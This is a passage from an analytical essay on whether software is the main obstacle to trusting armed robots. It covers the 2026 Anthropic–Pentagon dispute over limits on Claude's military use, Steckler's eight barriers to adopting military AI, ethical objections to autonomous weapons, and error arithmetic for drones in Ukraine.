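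A scale like this would give senior officials something more definite than "a sufficient standard", but a single number could obscure the conditions in which the robot was tested. A robot that has patrolled desert roads for a year might rate a 9 there and a 5 in a crowded market, where it has only been tested with actors. If the rating specified the place, officials could approve the robot for the roads and require more trials before it was used in the market.

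## Whether software is the main obstacle

Officials who rate a robot's readiness mostly judge its software. This focus makes sense if software is the main obstacle to trusting armed robots, but several writers think something else is. The question became a public dispute in 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the use of its Claude models.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 for work such as intelligence analysis and planning. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

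Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026). He wrote that frontier AI systems (the most capable general models) "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not object to such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but it had not accepted.

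Companies seldom argue that their own product isn't good enough, and Anthropic was risking an agreement worth up to $200 million. Amodei had also made the argument privately, in an email to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that the proposed limits came from knowing the models' "edge cases, and failure modes". A federal judge later quoted the email in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

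Still, Amodei's statement gives no failure rate and describes no test. It is plausible mainly because of measurements like those described earlier, in which the same model succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed on the next. It also concerns only general models like Claude, not the small image detectors on most drones. Phalanx has been able to fire at missiles by itself since the 1980s without any such model.

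The Pentagon hardly disputed Anthropic's point about reliability. According to the judge's account of a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* reported that two days later his spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons and simply wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes. Michael accused Amodei of wanting personal control of the US military. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) suggested that the dispute might come from differences in what each side meant by "autonomous".

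On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries. Anthropic sued. In August a California judge ruled that one designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld another designation, made under a broader 2018 law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

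That second designation still stands in December 2026. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has mostly moved to other suppliers. Its technology chief said in September that 90 per cent of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). But Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in October in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement.

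### Who decides whether it is good enough

Neither ruling depended on whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes the appeals judges' holding that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Under that reading, Anthropic could lose even if it was entirely right about its model.

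The dispute mixed a technical question, whether the model can do the job, with a political one, whether the supplier or the government should decide that. Better software would resolve only the technical question. If Anthropic built a model that chose the wrong target once in a million attacks, Amodei's reliability argument would no longer apply, but the Pentagon would still refuse a contract that gave a supplier a veto. If Anthropic had given way in February, Claude would have been just as unreliable the next day, and the Pentagon's testers would have had to measure how unreliable it was.

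People easily confuse the reliability of software with authority over its use. Michael asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile flying towards the United States. A defence official told reporters that Amodei had replied, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had already agreed to missile defence. The scenario is a poor test of reliability, because it is much easier to recognise an intercontinental missile than to tell whether a man in a doorway is a civilian. It is a much better test of authority, because nobody would want to have to phone a supplier with only minutes left.

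In practice Anthropic could not have stopped an attack, because its limits existed only in the contract. The California judge found that the company could not see the military's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once it was on military systems.

Michael also cited unpredictability, but as an argument against the supplier. In the memo behind the designation, he called Claude a "black box" that might hide biases and drift as Anthropic added data. The judge answered that a deployed model does not change by itself, and noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The appeals judges thought this missed the point, because the Pentagon would keep needing new versions and Anthropic's training would shape each one. Both courts may be right, but if the problem is that nobody can see inside a neural network, switching to a competitor's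 would not solve it.

### Eight barriers to adoption

Steckler asks a more practical question, which is what slows the American military's adoption of AI. The Carnegie paper uses autonomous drones as its case and lists eight barriers:

| Barrier | An example from the paper |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry the computers and sensors that the best software needs |
| Cultural inertia | The Army spent about a decade treating a drone as an accessory for helicopter pilots |
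| Bureaucratic processes | One office managed an armed drone's airframe and another its munition |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an outdated drone |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals |
| Testing and evaluation | A robot helicopter first flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 |
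| Integration | Units received new drones without guidance on how to fight with them |
| Oversight | In Afghanistan, pilots sometimes waited up to an hour for permission to attack |

Technical problems come first in sequence, because the other barriers do not matter until the machine works. But Steckler calls integration "possibly the most challenging" step and describes human oversight as "in some ways binding", at least in the near term. The paper does not rank the barriers numerically.

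Software can be the first obstacle to fielding a military robot without being the hardest. Suppose an army needs three years to perfect a robot's software, then two to build factories, then four to train its units. If the software were perfected tomorrow, the army would field the robot three years sooner but would still have to wait six years.

The Pentagon's Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous drones within two years but had delivered only hundreds by its deadline in August 2025. Two officials who worked on it told Steckler that bureaucratic hurdles were a key reason for the shortfall. Better target recognition would not have helped much. Steckler expects a major war to remove political obstacles first and to speed up the bureaucracy, but expects shortages of parts and the difficulty of fitting new weapons into units to persist.

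Yet some of the eight barriers are partly software problems. Testing takes so long because nobody can predict what a trained network will do by reading it, and commanders insist on approving attacks partly because they do not trust the machine to choose. In 2024, during the fighting with the Houthis, a US warship's captain put off installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training, but convincing test results might have persuaded the captain just as well. According to the paper itself, armies have not adopted fully autonomous systems at scale because humans still outperform them.

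Steckler also relies mostly on interviews, case histories and personal Army experience, which cannot show how much each barrier contributes. This evidence makes a good case that software is not the only thing keeping armed robots out of service, but it is weaker on what keeps people from trusting them.

### The people giving the orders

Armin Krishnan, a security scholar at East Carolina University, thinks the danger lies in human decision-makers. In an essay for E-International Relations, he argues that armies can certainly build and use autonomous weapons in ways that meet ethical standards, but that a government facing defeat might remove the safeguards, and a criminal one might turn its robots on its own people. He writes that robots would carry out a massacre without the hesitation human soldiers would normally show.

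If Krishnan is right, reliable software makes the problem worse, because a robot that never missed and never disobeyed would serve a dictator far better than one that misidentified half its targets. Amodei's other limit, on mass surveillance of Americans, rests on similar reasoning. He thought such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and a more capable Claude would only have strengthened that objection.

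Krishnan probably overestimates soldiers' inhibitions. Ordinary people have taken part in genocides, as in Rwanda in 1994. His argument also does not explain accidents, such as when Patriot batteries unintentionally killed allied airmen in 2003. He accepts that offensive robots could commit war crimes by misidentifying targets, and that the technology was not ready for offensive roles when he wrote. So he and Amodei seem to disagree less about the software than about which danger deserves more attention.

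### Telling civilians from fighters

Another reason Amodei gave for keeping people involved was that, without proper oversight, autonomous weapons could not be relied on to exercise the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a 2024 essay in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, summarises a related objection that critics such as the computer scientist Noel Sharkey and the campaign group Human Rights Watch have long raised. They doubt that machines can reliably tell fighters from civilians, or recognise fighters who are wounded or surrendering.

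Software that works correctly may still not be enough to identify a combatant. Suppose the patrol robot's software never mistakes a drill for a rifle, and the robot sees a man with a rifle outside the house. He may be an insurgent, a shopkeeper guarding his stock or a policeman out of uniform, and the camera image could be the same in each case. The difference lies in what he did yesterday, whom he works for and what he intends to do next.

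This is a software problem if the robot lacks the skill to interpret a scene. Better training could supply that skill, so the objection is then another form of the reliability argument. If the robot lacks information instead, a soldier in the same place may lack it too, although she can shout a question or ask a neighbour.

Sometimes a rule is missing. Testing cannot determine what the rule should be, so programmers can do nothing until somebody decides. For example, Steckler notes that aircrews under attack may shoot back without the usual clearance, but no rules of engagement yet settle whether a robot can act in self-defence. A soldier may fire early to save her own life. A robot has no life to save, so its owners could order it to wait for certainty and accept that it will sometimes be destroyed. They could also decide that a robot guarding soldiers should fire as early as a soldier would.

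The objection is most persuasive for weapons that attack people where civilians live, but it is weak for a gun that shoots at missiles over the open sea.

### Reliable for what, and for whom

The essay in *Ethik und Militär* does not accept the critics' conclusion. It argues that calling a weapon reliable or unreliable makes sense only for a particular task and user. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often when the marine using it keeps the sand out. Engineers already include the conditions in their definition of reliability, so the essay's contribution is to include the people who operate the weapon and the technicians who repair, arm and transport it.

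Its best example is the anti-radiation missile, which generally homes in on the strongest radio source ahead of it and cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If a crew fires it where both are present, it may well hit the civilian one. The missile has still behaved predictably, and according to the essay, the people who used it there are to blame. By the same reasoning, it might be acceptable for an army to send a fully autonomous robot to clear an enemy trench within a short time limit, because the army could lawfully have shelled the trench instead.

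Steckler's account of the Shadow, a reconnaissance drone, fits this argument. Infantry brigades valued it for its limited job of watching the ground. The Army then paired it with Apache attack helicopters, but it took too long to launch and performed poorly in wind and rain, so it could not keep up. Some units left it behind when they deployed, and a former operator said that aviation units saw it as "just a liability". Anthropic's position also depended on the task, if its spokesperson was right that the company accepted missile defence but refused autonomous warfare.

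But this requires a lot of the user. An officer can quickly learn the limits of an anti-radiation missile, but nobody can list all the limits of a neural network. The engineers found this when their detector missed two Marines walking past under a cardboard box. It would be unfair to blame an officer for ignoring a limit that the weapon's developers had not discovered.

The essay also holds that a system must be predictable to be called reliable. This requirement is too strong if it means predicting each action, as the earlier fighter pilot example showed.

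### What drones in Ukraine show

The war in Ukraine seems to directly contradict the claim that software is the main obstacle, because both armies use AI that often fails. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was used almost everywhere but could make mistakes. According to Steckler, the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for $300 per drone.

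A rough calculation shows why armies accept the failures. Most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Suppose one costs $500 and has a 15 per cent chance of arriving, the middle of the CSIS range given earlier for drones without AI guidance. The army then spends about $3,300 for each arrival. If a $300 guidance module raises the chance to 75 per cent, the middle of the range with guidance, each arrival costs about $1,070, even though a quarter of the drones still fail to arrive. The module would pay for itself even if it raised the chance to only 24 per cent.

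But an army can make up for misses by launching more drones. If each has a 15 per cent chance of getting through, five drones give a 56 per cent chance that at least one does, and fifteen give a 91 per cent chance. (This assumes that the drones fail independently, but a jammer could make many fail at once.) Launching more drones does not make up for hitting the wrong thing, because destroying the right lorry with a second drone does not undo the harm to people in a car that the first one struck.

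Mass production therefore makes misses tolerable but increases the number of wrong hits. Ukraine launches roughly 9,000 drones a day. If each were an $800 guided drone that chose its own target, and a quarter never arrived, the army would lose 2,250 drones worth $1.8 million a day, which a country at war can probably afford. If 1 per cent of the other 6,750 hit the wrong thing, they would cause about 68 wrongful strikes a day, and doubling production would double that number.

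Better navigation can even increase the harm. Suppose targeting software picks the wrong object for five drones in every 100. If 15 per cent of drones arrive, fewer than one of those five reaches the wrong object on average, but if 75 per cent arrive, nearly four do. An army that launched as many drones as before would therefore cause five times as many wrong hits, though one that launched fewer because it needed fewer would do no more harm than before for each target destroyed.

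Ukraine gives little evidence of how often software would choose wrongly, because people still choose nearly all the targets. Steckler writes that every uncrewed system there needs at least one human pilot, though Russia's V2U is a reported exception. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. When jamming began to cut pilots off from their drones, many units started using fibre-optic cable, which trails behind the drone and can't be jammed. A Ukrainian cable-guided drone won the first phase of a Pentagon competition in 2026, with 99.3 points out of 100. Armies use cable partly because it is cheap, but they would need much less of it if they trusted software to choose targets.

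Ukraine's way of testing is also better at catching drones that miss than drones that hit the wrong target. The country has cut the time it takes to approve new uncrewed systems from a year or two to as little as two weeks, and one soldier told Steckler that "if something goes bad, we simply stop using it". That works when a pilot can see the drone fall short, but a drone that chose wrong targets where its operators couldn't see might do so many times before anyone noticed. Even a miss is harmless only if the drone lands away from people, which is more likely in the fields along the front than in a city.

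### If the software became reliable

Suppose engineers solved the software problem in a narrow sense, so that an armed robot recognised objects correctly and followed its orders as dependably as an airliner's flight computer. The views described above predict different results:

| What people see as the main problem | Prediction if the software became highly reliable |
|---|---|
| Software | Armies quickly approve many more autonomous weapons, and accidental attacks become rare |
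| Steckler's eight barriers | Adoption stays slow in peacetime, because of factories, training and the need for human approval |
| Human decision-makers (Krishnan) | Accidents become rarer, but governments can commit atrocities more easily |
| Judgement about people | Robots stop confusing buses with tanks, but still attack people whom a careful soldier would have spared |
| Task and user (*Ethik und Militär*) | Robots do well where trained crews use them as tested, and most remaining failures come from using them elsewhere |

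Most of these could come true together. A robot could cause fewer accidents, serve a tyrant better and still misjudge the man with the rifle. The sharpest conflict is over speed, and older systems offer some evidence on each side. Phalanx did a fairly easy recognition task well enough for the US Navy to put it on warships four decades ago, regardless of the Pentagon's culture and bureaucracy. But the Navy has not installed the F-16's ground-avoidance system on its own fighters, although it attacks nobody and has a long record of saving pilots.
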